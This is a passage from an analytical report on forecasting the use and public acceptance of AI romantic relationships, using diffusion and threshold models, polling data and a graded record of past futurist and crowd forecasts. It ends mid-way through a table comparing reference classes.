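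| Group | Rogers | Bass model, eleven consumer durables | Bass model, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 0.2–2.9% | 3% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 9.5–20% | 12% |
| Early majority | 34% | 29–32% | 31% |
| Late majority | 34% | 29–32% | 31% |
| Laggards | 16% | 21–24% | 23% |

The percentages attached to these labels are shares of eventual adopters, whose number nobody knows until the process is over, so a low level of use does not show that growth is at an early stage. If 2.4% of adults now use AI for romance and 40% eventually will, today's users are early adopters. If only 3% ever will, four fifths of them have already adopted it and most of the rest are laggards.

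The model's contact effect also depends on adopters talking. Mahajan and colleagues surveyed subscribers to 23 computer magazines, 834 of whom owned a personal computer. Among the early adopters, 44% frequently advised others on which computer to buy, compared with 10% of the laggards. People who hide an AI relationship cannot recommend it to friends, although they can recommend it anonymously online. Stigma may therefore lower q itself, in which case a value estimated from computers would be too high for AI relationships.

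### A curve fitted to online dating

Pew found in 2008 that 3% of American adults had used a dating site, and in 2015 that 15% had used a dating site or app. A forecaster in 2015 could have fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to these two points, with log-odds rising by 0.249 a year. The curve predicts 32% for 2019 and 50% for 2022, but Pew found 30% both times. The forecast was therefore 2 points too high after four years and 20 points too high after seven. Pew's change of survey mode probably raised the 2019 figure, making the four-year forecast look more accurate than it was.

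The result also depends heavily on the first data point. A forecaster who started from Pew's 3% for 2005, which counts only people who had met their partner online, would spread the same rise over ten years and predict 26% for 2019 and 37% for 2022. Starting from the roughly 8% of adults who said yes to Pew's broader question in 2005 gives 19% and 22%.

The ceiling causes even more trouble. Each curve in this table passes exactly through 3% in 2008 and 15% in 2015.

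| Assumed ceiling | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of adults | 10.4% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| 40% of adults | 10.1% | 26% | 33% | 39% |
| 100% of adults | 9.7% | 32% | 50% | 88% |
| Pew's surveys | 11% | 30% | 30% | – |

In 2013 the three curves are less than one point apart, too small a difference for a survey of 2,252 people to detect. By 2030 they are 58 points apart. Early data therefore cannot determine the ceiling of an S-curve, because curves with very different ceilings are nearly identical at that stage. None of the three matches the later surveys either, because they all rise between 2019 and 2022, and Pew's figure did not.

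A forecaster might estimate the ceiling from the data along with p and q. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) showed that this tends to produce a ceiling just above the latest observation. In twelve real innovations, each 10% increase in observed adoption went with an increase of about 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in q. The same drift appeared in data simulated from a true Bass process, even though the model was exactly right. In conditions typical of marketing data, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and q 30% too high. Making the model more flexible made the drift worse. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the curve is skewed differently,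 so no standard correction will fix them.

It is just as easy to mistake the latest level for the ceiling by eye, as with the temporary plateau in couples meeting online.

Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling separately, for example from a survey of people's long-term intentions, and using at least four observations to estimate the rest. For AI relationships, that would mean relying on polls such as Verasight's, in which 92% of adults said they were unlikely to consider an AI partner. Taken literally, that result implies a ceiling of about 8%. But respondents in 2026 were judging today's chatbots, so the poll may underestimate eventual adoption. AT&T's experience with the Picturephone shows that stated interest can also badly overestimate demand.

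### Borrowing parameters from similar products

Before a product has any sales history, forecasters often take p and q from an older product that seems similar, which amounts to using a reference class with one member. In one case, managers planning a satellite television service had to judge whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s, and they chose cable.

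In *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested the practice on American consumer electronics. They used the p and q of 23 products launched before 1995, including video recorders and cordless phones, to forecast annual sales of 21 products launched afterwards, such as digital cameras and smartphones. To pick the closest analogies, they compared the products on 13 traits, such as portability, price relative to income, and whether people used them mainly to talk to each other. The table gives the average error as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales.

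| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fitted afterwards to the product's own sales | 14% |
| The best single analogy, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| The average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| The average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| A regression on the products' traits | 54% |
| A weighted average of the three most similar products | 59% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
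| A single product chosen at random | 69% |
| Averages published by other researchers (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Averaging several products helped more than careful selection did, though using more than five or six added little. These errors understate what a real forecaster would face, because Goodwin and colleagues gave every method the correct ceiling, which a real forecaster would not know. They also left out older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, so quick failures had no influence on the forecasts.

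Part of the error came from change over time. Products launched after 1995 had a q about 0.49 higher than earlier ones, after allowing for the length of each series, so forecasts based on the older products underestimated growth. In a separate set of 54 products in five groups, ranging from farm equipment to consumer electronics, the groups did not differ significantly in p or q after controlling for other factors. Classifying a product as an intimate technology may therefore help a forecaster little more than classifying it as a medical device or a household appliance.

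Online dating provides another test of the Bass model. Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had known that about 37% of adults would eventually try it, and had combined that ceiling with the average p and q. The model would have put use at 30% of adults in 2005 and 35% in 2008. Pew found 3% in 2008. Telephone surveys probably missed some users, but they are unlikely to have missed eleven out of every twelve.

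One reason for the error is the starting date. Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that the Bass model assumes people begin influencing each other as soon as a product launches, but a product can be on the market for years before sales take off. Two products with very different waiting times can have nearly the same p and q. The wait has been getting shorter for newer technologies, and growth of the same product varies widely between countries. A forecaster who applies an American curve to Japan, or a 1995 curve to 2026, is therefore assuming conditions that may not hold.

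None of this makes unaided judgment a better choice. In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) still recommend putting formal models at the core of the forecasting process. Their earlier results suggest using several analogies and expecting errors of 50% or more.

### Thresholds

In the Bass model, everyone who has not yet adopted is equally open to influence. This assumption fits stigmatized behavior poorly, because people differ in how many others must join them before they will do something others disapprove of. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act first. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, migration and women in Korean villages deciding whether to use birth control.

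In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If one person has each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, and the riot would end with one rioter. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

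If r(t) is the share who have joined at step t, and G(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

The process stops where G(r) = r. Granovetter used this condition to study crowds of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, the riot stops growing at about six people. If it is slightly larger, nearly everyone joins, even though the average threshold is the same.

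In AI relationships, this model best fits the act of telling other people, since anyone can begin such a relationship in private. A person might mention an AI partner once two friends have done so, or only once one adult in ten is open about it. If there is a gap near the bottom of the distribution of these thresholds, a few people would go public and hardly anyone would follow, even if many would do so once slightly more people had.

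Friends can influence a person's decision to join more than strangers do. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, so someone with a threshold of 50% would hold back. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join. People in forums for AI relationships are surrounded by others like themselves, so they can be open about their relationships there long before they would mention them at work.

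Chance also affects the outcome. If the crowd of 100 is a random draw from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, there is a 37% chance that it contains nobody with a threshold of zero, and a 14% chance that it contains exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of one. About half of these crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none. Similarly, two towns with identical attitudes could differ greatly in how openly people behave.

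The threshold model assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never act too early. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) relaxed this assumption in simulations. Each person's probability of acting rose steeply around their threshold, so people occasionally joined in too soon or held back too long. A little of this randomness made outcomes more predictable, because someone acting early could fill a gap between thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the cascade. The randomness could also start a cascade in a group where nobody had a threshold of zero, and both effects were stronger in larger groups. In a population the size of a country's, someone will almost always go first, as Akihiko Kondo and the Replika user Sara Megan Kay did, so the uncertainty is about how many people are ready to follow.

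### Preference falsification

Thresholds affect what people say as well as what they do. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why major revolutions come as a surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, a habit he called preference falsification. The government therefore looks more secure than it is. A small event can make the opposition seem slightly larger, which persuades a few more people to speak, who in turn persuade others. If the government falls, its collapse looks inevitable in hindsight. Kuran later applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where the revolutions surprised even the participants.

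Under this theory, public disapproval of AI relationships could be much greater than private disapproval. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a colleague's AI boyfriend may still laugh along when others mock the relationship. If many people do this, public acceptance could rise abruptly once a few of them stop. But people can also overstate their tolerance, for example by telling a pollster that they don't judge anyone when they do. In that case, acceptance is weaker than it looks and could fall suddenly.

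This makes the theory hard to test in advance, because a poll that found 70% disapproval could reflect private disapproval of 70% or 40%. Asking the same question in different ways can help. If people are more tolerant on an anonymous form than to an interviewer, some of them are overstating their disapproval. A list experiment hides individual answers. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and one more, such as that it is all right for another adult to have an AI relationship. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the extra statement, without anyone having to admit to it.

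### Tipping points

The sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested in 2018 how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention. They put people into online groups of about 20 to 30, paired them off repeatedly, and showed each pair a photograph of a face to name. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost some if they did not, so each group soon settled on one. The researchers then planted people in the groups who always used a different name. Most of the group switched to the new name when these people made up about a quarter of it or more, but the old name survived when they made up less.

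The 25% figure comes from a game in which two partners lost money whenever one used the old name and the other used the new one, although it is often quoted as a general law of social change. A person who disapproves of AI relationships loses nothing when a neighbour approves of them, so a minority would have less power to change that person's mind. Centola and colleagues expected the critical size of the minority to vary with the setting. The experiment also had nobody committed to the old name, whereas AI relationships have opponents who will not change their minds however many people disagree with them.

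A committed minority of 25% is different from 25% acceptance in a poll, because most people who accept a practice never argue for it. Acceptance of polygamy came close to 25% in Gallup's polls and then slipped. For AI relationships, the committed minority would be the people who openly defend them. They must make up far less than a quarter of American adults, though they could be a quarter of some friendship groups or online communities.

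All these models predict a long quiet period followed by sudden change. The timing is hard to foresee in these models because the thresholds and private opinions that determine it are hidden until people act on them, and a difference too small for any survey to detect can decide whether the change happens at all. A forecaster who believes in tipping points should therefore spread the probability of a sudden change over many years and allow a large chance that it never comes.

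Polls on intimate technologies and norms show few clear jumps in acceptance. Acceptance of online dating and same-sex marriage grew gradually. The closest thing to a jump is the rise in approval of interracial marriage between 1994 and 1997. Disclosure may have changed more suddenly than acceptance in some of these cases, but pollsters did not track it.

### The logit slope

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing how fast different attitudes change. A rise from 50% to 55% is easier than one from 4% to 9%, which more than doubles the number of supporters, and no rise can go past 100%. The logit slope avoids both problems by measuring change in the log-odds, or logit, of a percentage:

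logit slope = (logit P₂ − logit P₁) / years, where logit P = ln(P / (1 − P))

Among internet users, the share who called online dating a good way to meet people rose from 44% in 2005 to 59% in 2013. The logit of that share rose from −0.241 to 0.364, a slope of 0.076 a year over eight years, so the odds that an internet user approved rose by about 8% a year. Given sampling error alone, the slope could be between roughly 0.06 and 0.09. Using the more exact interval of seven and a half years would raise the estimate to 0.08.

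A constant slope in log-odds implies slow change at the extremes and faster change in the middle. At 0.076 a year, approval rises by about 0.7 points a year from a level of 10% and by 1.9 points a year from 50%. Reaching 50% would take 29 years from 10%, 18 years from 20%, and 11 years from 30%, so the time needed depends on the starting level as well as the slope.

Pew's 2015 survey allows a small check. Extending the 2005–2013 logit slope by two years predicts that 63% of internet users would call online dating a good way to meet people, and Pew found 62%. The share who thought online daters were desperate had fallen from 29% to 21%, and the same calculation predicts 19%, which is what Pew found. Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but the period is short, and straight lines drawn through the percentages would have done about as well. The logit slope has a greater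 advantage at low levels of acceptance and over long periods. No intimate technology has a suitable series for testing it under those conditions.

The slope summarizes a trend but does not explain it. Extrapolating from it also means assuming that the trend will continue toward 100%, but support for same-sex marriage did not keep rising that way.

### Why acceptance needs a different model from use

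The Bass model can describe the share of people who have ever used a technology, because nobody can undo having used it. Acceptance, however, can fall, since a person who approved last year can disapprove this year. It also doesn't start at zero, as most Americans favoured IVF when hardly any had used it. And more people can accept a technology than will ever use it.

The Bass model also includes only one kind of social influence, adopters drawing other people in. Lilien and colleagues list this among its limitations, along with the assumption that everyone can come into contact with everyone else. When a norm is disputed, people who disapprove also try to persuade others, and they may outnumber the users by thirty to one.

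A better starting point is to let people move in both directions. If a is the share of disapprovers who come to approve each year, and b is the share of approvers who turn against the practice, then

next year's approval = A + a(1 − A) − bA

where A is this year's approval. Approval settles at a/(a + b), whatever the starting level. With a at 6% and b at 3%, it would rise from 20% to about 48% in ten years and level off at 67%. If a hostile campaign or a series of scandals then doubled b to 6%, approval would drift back toward 50%. Cohort replacement would add another flow.

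This version can produce a plateau or a reversal without special explanation. Its drawback is that an ordinary poll shows only the net change. Approval that stays at 40% for five years could mean that nobody has changed their mind, or that a tenth of the public has switched in each direction. Pollsters can tell these apart only with a panel, in which they question the same people again.

### Matching models to measures

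Each of the five meanings of acceptance needs its own approach, and surveys of AI relationships do not yet provide the data for any of these approaches.

| Measure | Suitable model | Data needed for AI relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Bass or logistic curve, run with several assumed ceilings | At least four surveys with the same wording and time window |
| Willingness to disclose | Thresholds | Whom users have told, and how many others would have to be open first |
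| Knowing someone who does it | Calculation from use and disclosure | Both of the above, and how users cluster among acquaintances |
| Approval of others' use | Logit slope, or two-way flows if there is a panel | One strict question about other people's relationships, asked repeatedly |
| Legal recognition | None of these | A record of bills and court cases in comparable disputes |

If Elon University repeated its 2026 questions about use every year, by 2029 it would have the minimum four observations needed to fit the Bass model, but the estimated ceiling on adoption would still be mostly guesswork. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in romantic chat from Elon's 2.4% to 3.5%, each survey would need about 3,700 people, nearly as many as Elon screened. Past-month use would need its own series, because the Bass model does not account for people who try an AI relationship and give it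 up.

Acceptance would be easier to track than use, because more people have an opinion about AI relationships than have an AI partner. If 30% of adults accepted AI relationships today and that share grew as fast as approval of online dating did, it would rise about 1.6 points a year. Two surveys of 1,000 people each would need to be about four years apart to detect that change reliably. Adding a list experiment to the first survey would show whether people's answers to direct questions can be trusted, though it would need several times as many respondents for a precise estimate.

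## How past forecasts of intimate technology turned out

Nobody yet has the data needed to apply diffusion models to AI relationships. Futurists have still been forecasting romance with machines for decades, and some named a year, so we can check their forecasts. The best-known dated forecasts came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher David Levy, the technology analyst Stowe Boyd, the futurologist Ian Pearson and the dating company eHarmony.

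| Forecast | Made | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are starting to take automated personalities as companions and lovers (Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2019 | Right, on a small scale |
| Massachusetts is the first place to legalize marriage to a robot (Levy) | 2007 | About 2050 | No American state recognizes such marriages |
| 70% of relationships begin online (eHarmony) | 2013 | 2040 | 32% in Britain in 2015–2019 |
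| Robotic sex partners are commonplace, though scorned (Boyd) | 2014 | 2025 | Still rare |
| Some rich households use robots for sex (Pearson) | 2015 | 2025 | Probably right, on a very small scale |
| Sex with robots overtakes sex between people (Pearson) | 2015 | 2050 | No sign of it |
| Just over half of new British relationships begin online (eHarmony) | 2019 | 2035 | 32% in 2015–2019 |

None of these is strictly a forecast of acceptance. Boyd and Pearson mentioned disapproval but did not quantify it, and the others are about use or the law.

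### Automated personalities by 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that in 2019 people would be beginning to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. By the end of that year, Replika was two years old and Akihiko Kondo had held a wedding with a talking projection of Hatsune Miku. The forecast was right, but it said only that people would be "beginning" to have such relationships, so a few thousand users worldwide would have been enough to fulfil it.

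Kurzweil's reasoning was less successful. He based his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power, and expected a $6,000 computer in 2019 to perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion, some 1,800 times fewer. People grew attached to chatbots that required far less computing power than he had in mind.

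In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements Kurzweil had made about 2019. They rated about half false, another 15% weakly false, and roughly a quarter true or weakly true. The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false. Two of these predicted that simulated touch would be popular for sex with human or artificial partners, and that many people would prefer it even when a human partner was nearby.

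Futurists' accuracy scores vary widely depending on who does the grading. Kurzweil judged 89 of 108 earlier predictions "entirely correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, while volunteers who graded the predictions for 2009 found about as many wrong as right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The scores differ partly because the graders used different lists and partly because vaguely worded predictions leave a lot of room for generous grading. Quoting only the line about automated lovers picks out a success from a list that was mostly wrong.

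### Marriage to a robot by 2050

Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) forecast that people would love, befriend and marry robots by 2050 (Suk Gersen, *Sex Lex Machina*, 2019). That October, Levy named Massachusetts as the first place likely to legalize such marriages, in an interview quoted in *Mass Movement to Mechanical Mates?* (2007). He chose it because it was more liberal than most states and had led the way on same-sex marriage, according to Mombian's *Will Massachusetts Legalize Robot-Human Marriage?* (2007). At a London conference in 2016, Levy said more firmly that the first marriage would come "before, not after 2050" (IBTimes UK, *Computer says yes*).

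Levy gave his reasons in a 2008 interview with *Scientific American*. He expected that within 40 or 50 years, everyone of marriageable age would have grown up surrounded by electronics and would find androids fairly normal as partners. He pointed out that marriage had already changed to include same-sex and interracial couples, and that people were falling in love in internet chat rooms, where in his view it hardly mattered who or what was at the other end. He called the outcome inevitable and said he would be "absolutely astounded" if his forecast proved completely wrong.

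The forecast has 24 years left, but Pew's 2026 surveys already count against the argument about generations. Americans under 30 grew up with electronics and use chatbots for companionship far more than older people do, yet they don't view that use more favorably.

Levy also expected sex with robots to seem geeky until a magazine like *Cosmopolitan* ran an enthusiastic first-person account, after which many people would want to try it. The press has since run many stories about people who love artificial characters, and none seems to have caused a surge of interest. However, most of those stories treated the person as a curiosity, so they do not quite test his prediction.

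Adrian Cheok, who organized conferences on the subject with Levy, defended the 2050 date in 2016 with the same two precedents, so the two men's forecasts should count as one. Cheok also argued that a robot would be better than a bad marriage (Berenson). That may be a reason to want a robot spouse, but it has no bearing on whether a legislature would allow the marriage.

### Sex with robots by 2025

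In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they created by 2025. Boyd, of GigaOM Research, predicted in his reply that robotic sex partners would be "a commonplace", though a source of scorn and division (Fortune's *Robots could soon be in your office … and your bedroom* (2014)). Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) notes that the experts volunteered and do not represent anyone else. Suk Gersen's footnote nevertheless cites Boyd's aside as Pew's own prediction.

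Critics objected straight away. Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center's AI, Robotics and the Future* relays the writer Sofge's complaint that sex robots did not really exist, despite hundreds of articles about the few companies trying to build them. Boyd was wrong about how common sex robots would be by 2025. But Boyd distinguished use from approval, expecting people to scorn the practice even as it spread, and that describes AI relationships fairly well.

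Pearson's forecast became much more famous, largely because newspapers changed it. Larson writes in *Of course we’ll all be having sex with robots by 2050* that the British sex toy retailer Bondara commissioned a report from Pearson in 2015, partly to advertise its own internet-connected devices. According to IBTimes UK, Pearson predicted that high-income households might begin some forms of robot sex by 2025, that virtual sex would be as casual as browsing pornography by 2030, that many people would own toys linked to virtual reality by 2035, and that sex with robots would overtake sex between humans by 2050.

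The Sun turned this into the headline "Women Will Be Having More Sex With Robots Than Men by 2025", which other newspapers read in two ways. Business Standard's *Women to swap men for sex robots by 2025* took it to mean that women would prefer robots to men, and the Star, a Kenyan newspaper, that women would want robots more than men would. Pearson had claimed neither for 2025. In an interview with Guarino, in *Futurologist*, Pearson said that robot sex was a small market and would still be one in 2025.

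That was about right, but it predicted very little change. In December 2024 Pearson complained to Know Your Meme (*Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'*, 2024) that the tabloids had distorted the report, and restated its claim as robots "starting in 2025" and maybe catching up with humans by 2050. Maybe catching up is a weaker claim than overtaking, so Pearson had softened the long-range forecast too.

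Pearson's reasoning for 2050 was weak. Pearson extrapolated spending on sex and expected the market to triple in 20 years and grow sevenfold by 2050 (IBTimes UK's *Rise of the sexbot*). Both figures imply growth of a little under 6% a year, but the extra money need not go on robots. On stigma, Pearson argued that people already used vibrators and would lose their reservations as robots became more lifelike, but didn't say how many people would change their minds, or when.

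At a London event sponsored by Bondara, Pearson also suggested that smart machines might appear within ten years and demand sex lives (Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines* (2015)). That period ended in November 2025 without a credible example of such a demand.

### Sex robots today

The only recent sales figure is a rough estimate from Bedbible, which tracks the adult industry. It estimated that companies sold 156 sex robots a day in 2024, or about 57,000 a year, according to *Robots to become new sex partners much sooner, experts warn* (Aluoch, 2025). By contrast, *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) counted 1.1 to 2.2 billion visits a month to 110 AI companion platforms. Even if each user visited a hundred times a month, that would be at least 11 million people. The average visit lasted only three and a half minutes, so many of these people can't have been deeply involved.

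Polls had suggested a larger market for sex robots. *Our Sexual Future with Robots* (Foundation for Responsible Robotics, 2017) collected surveys, and IBTimes UK's *Sex robots could be revolutionary* reported its highest figures as two thirds of men and about 30% of women in favour of using the robots. Culture Reframed notes that the polls came from the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and that interest was significantly lower among women, the group in The Sun's headline.

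Scheutz and Arnold described their survey in *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* (2016) as the first systematic one on the subject. They asked which uses of a sex robot were appropriate, which is closer to measuring acceptance than asking who wants one. Women found fewer uses appropriate than men did.

These surveys and the 2026 survey of six economies cannot be combined into a trend, because they covered different countries and measured different things, such as being in favour of sex robots, finding a use appropriate and being willing to consider a doll. The 17% willing to consider a doll in 2026 is not evidence of a collapse from the 2017 figure of "two thirds of men", which was the highest from several polls and covered only one sex. The surveys do support the conclusion that far more people told pollsters they were interested than ever bought a robot, as happened with the Picturephone.

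### Why text came before bodies

Most of these forecasters expected an artificial partner to have a body, but people became attached to text and voice on a phone. The forecasters already had the ideas they needed to predict this. Pearson told Guarino that sex robots lacked emotional and sexual intelligence, and expected everything to change once they could talk back. Levy had noticed that people fell in love in chat rooms without seeing anyone. His *Falling in love with a Companion* even drops the robot and predicts that significant numbers of people will fall in love with software. That is the closest any of them came to what happened, but the paper gives no date more specific than "in the foreseeable future", and the press paid more attention to the robots.

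Manufacturers also assumed that artificial companions would have bodies. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics observed that companies began with a sexual body and saw commercial value in adding conversation and companionship. But conversation turned out to sell without the body. Software costs almost nothing to copy, runs on a device people already own and doesn't have to be hidden in the bedroom, whereas each robot has to be built, shipped, paid for and hidden.

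*The Future of Dating* (2015), by eHarmony and Imperial College Business School, also focused on the body. It predicted that by 2040 people would go on virtual dates with smell, taste and touch, and hold hands from separate homes. Students at the school extrapolated from data speeds going back before 1800 to forecast 952 billion bits a second in 2040, far more than the 2.85 million they thought the senses needed. Their chart gives the requirement in kilobits, so the figure should be 2.85 billion, which the forecast speed still comfortably exceeds. But virtual touch would also need a device that could reproduce the feel of a hand, which the students' calculation didn't cover. The forecast includes artificial intelligence only as a coach that suggests jokes and venues to people on dates with each other.

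Sex robots may still arrive. In 2024 Pearson expected owners of household robots to modify them for sex soon after such robots became affordable. If that happens, any tolerance people have built up for text companions may not extend to the robots, because visitors can see them and far fewer people say they want them.

### Meeting online by 2040

eHarmony's forecasts about how couples meet started from something that was already common, and they look the most likely to come true. The company dates its first one to 2013 in one report and to 2014 in another. It also words the claim in two ways, as 70% of relationships beginning online by 2040 and as "up to 70%" of couples, which any lower figure would satisfy. By the time WPR's *Technology May Be Changing Way People Meet But Courtship Remains Same* repeated it, 70% of couples "will have met online" by 2040, and the source was simply Imperial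 College. Couples who will have met online by 2040 include those who met decades earlier, so that version is far harder to achieve than 70% of new relationships. It also leaves out the dating company that paid for the work.

In 2019 another group of Imperial students working for eHarmony forecast that just over half of new British relationships would begin online in 2035, and that more than half of babies born in 2037 would have parents who met online. They combined official birth rates with a survey of 4,008 adults (Singleton, *By 2037 half of babies likely to be born to couples who*). Of relationships that started between 2015 and 2019, 32% began online, up from 19% for 2005 to 2014.

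Those two figures give a logit slope of about 0.09 a year, measured between the midpoints of the periods. At that rate, 50% of new relationships would begin online by about 2026 and 70% by about 2035. The students' forecast of 50% by 2035 therefore implies that growth will slow to less than half its earlier pace. That could be reasonable, since use of dating apps has levelled off in the United States. But it is hard to reconcile with eHarmony's earlier forecast, which the sponsor has also promoted, because going from 50% in 2035 to 70% in 2040 would take growth about four times as fast as the students assumed.

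The Australian version, Monash University's *Rise of the ebabies*, forecasts that by 2038 most babies will have parents who met online, but that most couples will not meet online until 2040. Babies generally arrive some time after their parents meet, so the order should be the reverse unless couples who meet online have many more children or have them much sooner.

In the United States, 39% of new heterosexual couples were already meeting online in 2017, which suggests that the British date of 2035 is, if anything, cautious. eHarmony had a commercial interest in predicting a rapid shift to meeting online, yet it may have underestimated how quickly the shift would happen.

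### Crowd forecasts

On Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts and are scored for accuracy, MaxR (2021) asked for the largest customer base that a single romantic AI companion would reach before 2025. The median forecast from 83 people was 5.84 million. The middle half of the probability ran from 1.08 million to 23.6 million, and the chance of more than 30 million was put at 21%. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in February 2025, so nobody received a score.

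The likely answer depends on what "customer" means. Replika had 10 million registered users by January 2022, according to Manifold's *Will there be an AI Companion app (friend, girlfriend, partner etc.)*. By that measure the median was too low, and it stayed too low for the remaining year and a half in which forecasters could raise it. If "customer" meant someone who paid, the median may have been too high. Forecasts of an AI companion's popularity are of little use unless they define a user, and surveys of AI relationships have the same problem.

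Metaculus also asked its users to guess the results of the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute had run with 1,232 American adults at the end of 2021. The forecasters guessed in March 2022, before the results came out, so they were estimating current opinion, which should be easier than predicting a change in it. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compares their guesses with the survey results. Except on the first question, the published percentages leave out people with no opinion, so the last column adds them back.

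| Share of US adults who agreed | Metaculus median (middle half) | Survey, as published | Survey, including "no opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 38.6% (27–51%) | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% (53–78%) | 69.2% | 63% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 24.4% (13–38%) | 57.7% | 48% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% (8–25%) | 37.2% | 32% |
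| AI welfare is among the most important social issues | 3.7% (1.5–6.7%) | 30.3% | 27% |

The Metaculus crowd was close on what Americans believed about AI but far off on what they thought people should do about it. Adding back respondents with no opinion narrows the gap on legal rights, but the actual figure is still twice the forecast. Metaculus gives a negative score to a forecast that does worse than spreading the probability evenly over every possible answer. The forecast on legal rights scored −20.5, while the forecast of beliefs about whether AI could be sentient scored 29.

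Some of the error may come from the survey. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, and it is hard to believe that 27% of Americans ranked robot welfare among the most important issues of 2021. The forecasters may have judged people's concerns correctly but not how they would answer the survey.

The Sentience Institute's researchers also struggled to predict the results, although they had written the questions. Before collecting data, they gave an 80% range for each of 77 results. With well-calibrated ranges, about 62 results would have fallen inside, but 53 did. In 18 of the 24 misses, the forecast was too low.

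The previous poll would have been a better guide than either group's judgment. Anthis and Ladak (2024) report that 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023, one point from the 2021 figure. Support for a ban changed more, from 58% to 69%, but repeating the 2021 figure would still have produced a much smaller error than the Metaculus crowd's. Forecasters estimating how many people accept AI relationships have no earlier poll to repeat, and the AIMS results suggest their estimates could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

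### How far to trust the record

Long-range technology forecasts are generally hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for a grantmaking foundation, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that past exercises taught little. The forecasts were often too vague to grade, rarely included confidence levels, and seldom came with a baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser also found that most arguments about whether such forecasting works rested on lists of examples.

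The forecasts of intimate technology share these faults. None of the futurists attached a probability, and words like "beginning" and "commonplace" have no agreed threshold. The forecasts can still be compared with a baseline prediction of no change, which would have been wrong about Kurzweil's automated personalities, but more accurate than Boyd on sex robots in 2025 and about as accurate as Pearson. Only these three forecasts have reached their target dates, which is too few to estimate a general success rate.

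The sample also favors bold forecasts. Boyd's remark was one of 1,896 answers, and Kurzweil's line was one of more than a hundred statements. They are famous because they were startling. A forecaster who said in 1999 that nearly everyone would still be dating humans in 2019 would have been right, but the forecast would have been forgotten. So the list probably exaggerates how much change forecasters as a whole expected.

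Several of the forecasters had something to sell. Kurzweil's publisher advertised his 1999 book by promising automated "teachers, companions, and lovers" (Social Science Research Council), and Kurzweil later co-founded a business that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technology. Levy had a book to promote, Bondara sold sex toys, and eHarmony sold subscriptions. But having no stake did not guarantee accuracy. Boyd, who seems to have gained little from the prediction, was plainly wrong, while eHarmony's numbers may well turn out to be too low.

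Money probably had more influence on which forecasts reached the public. A company pays for a report because it expects newspapers to print the result, and newspapers keep printing it. The Sun's headline had named the year 2025, and in August of that year the Star cited Pearson in a story announcing that robots would become sex partners "much sooner".

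## Which reference classes fit AI relationships

Most forecasts of romance with machines rest on one or two precedents. Levy and Cheok used interracial and same-sex marriage, and Dehnert and Van Ouytsel used online dating. The table also includes less commonly cited cases, such as pornography and affairs, which Gallup has polled on for years.

| Case | What people objected to | Human on the other side? | Easy to hide? | Effect on human partnerships | Who gains as it spreads | Speed of change |
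|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
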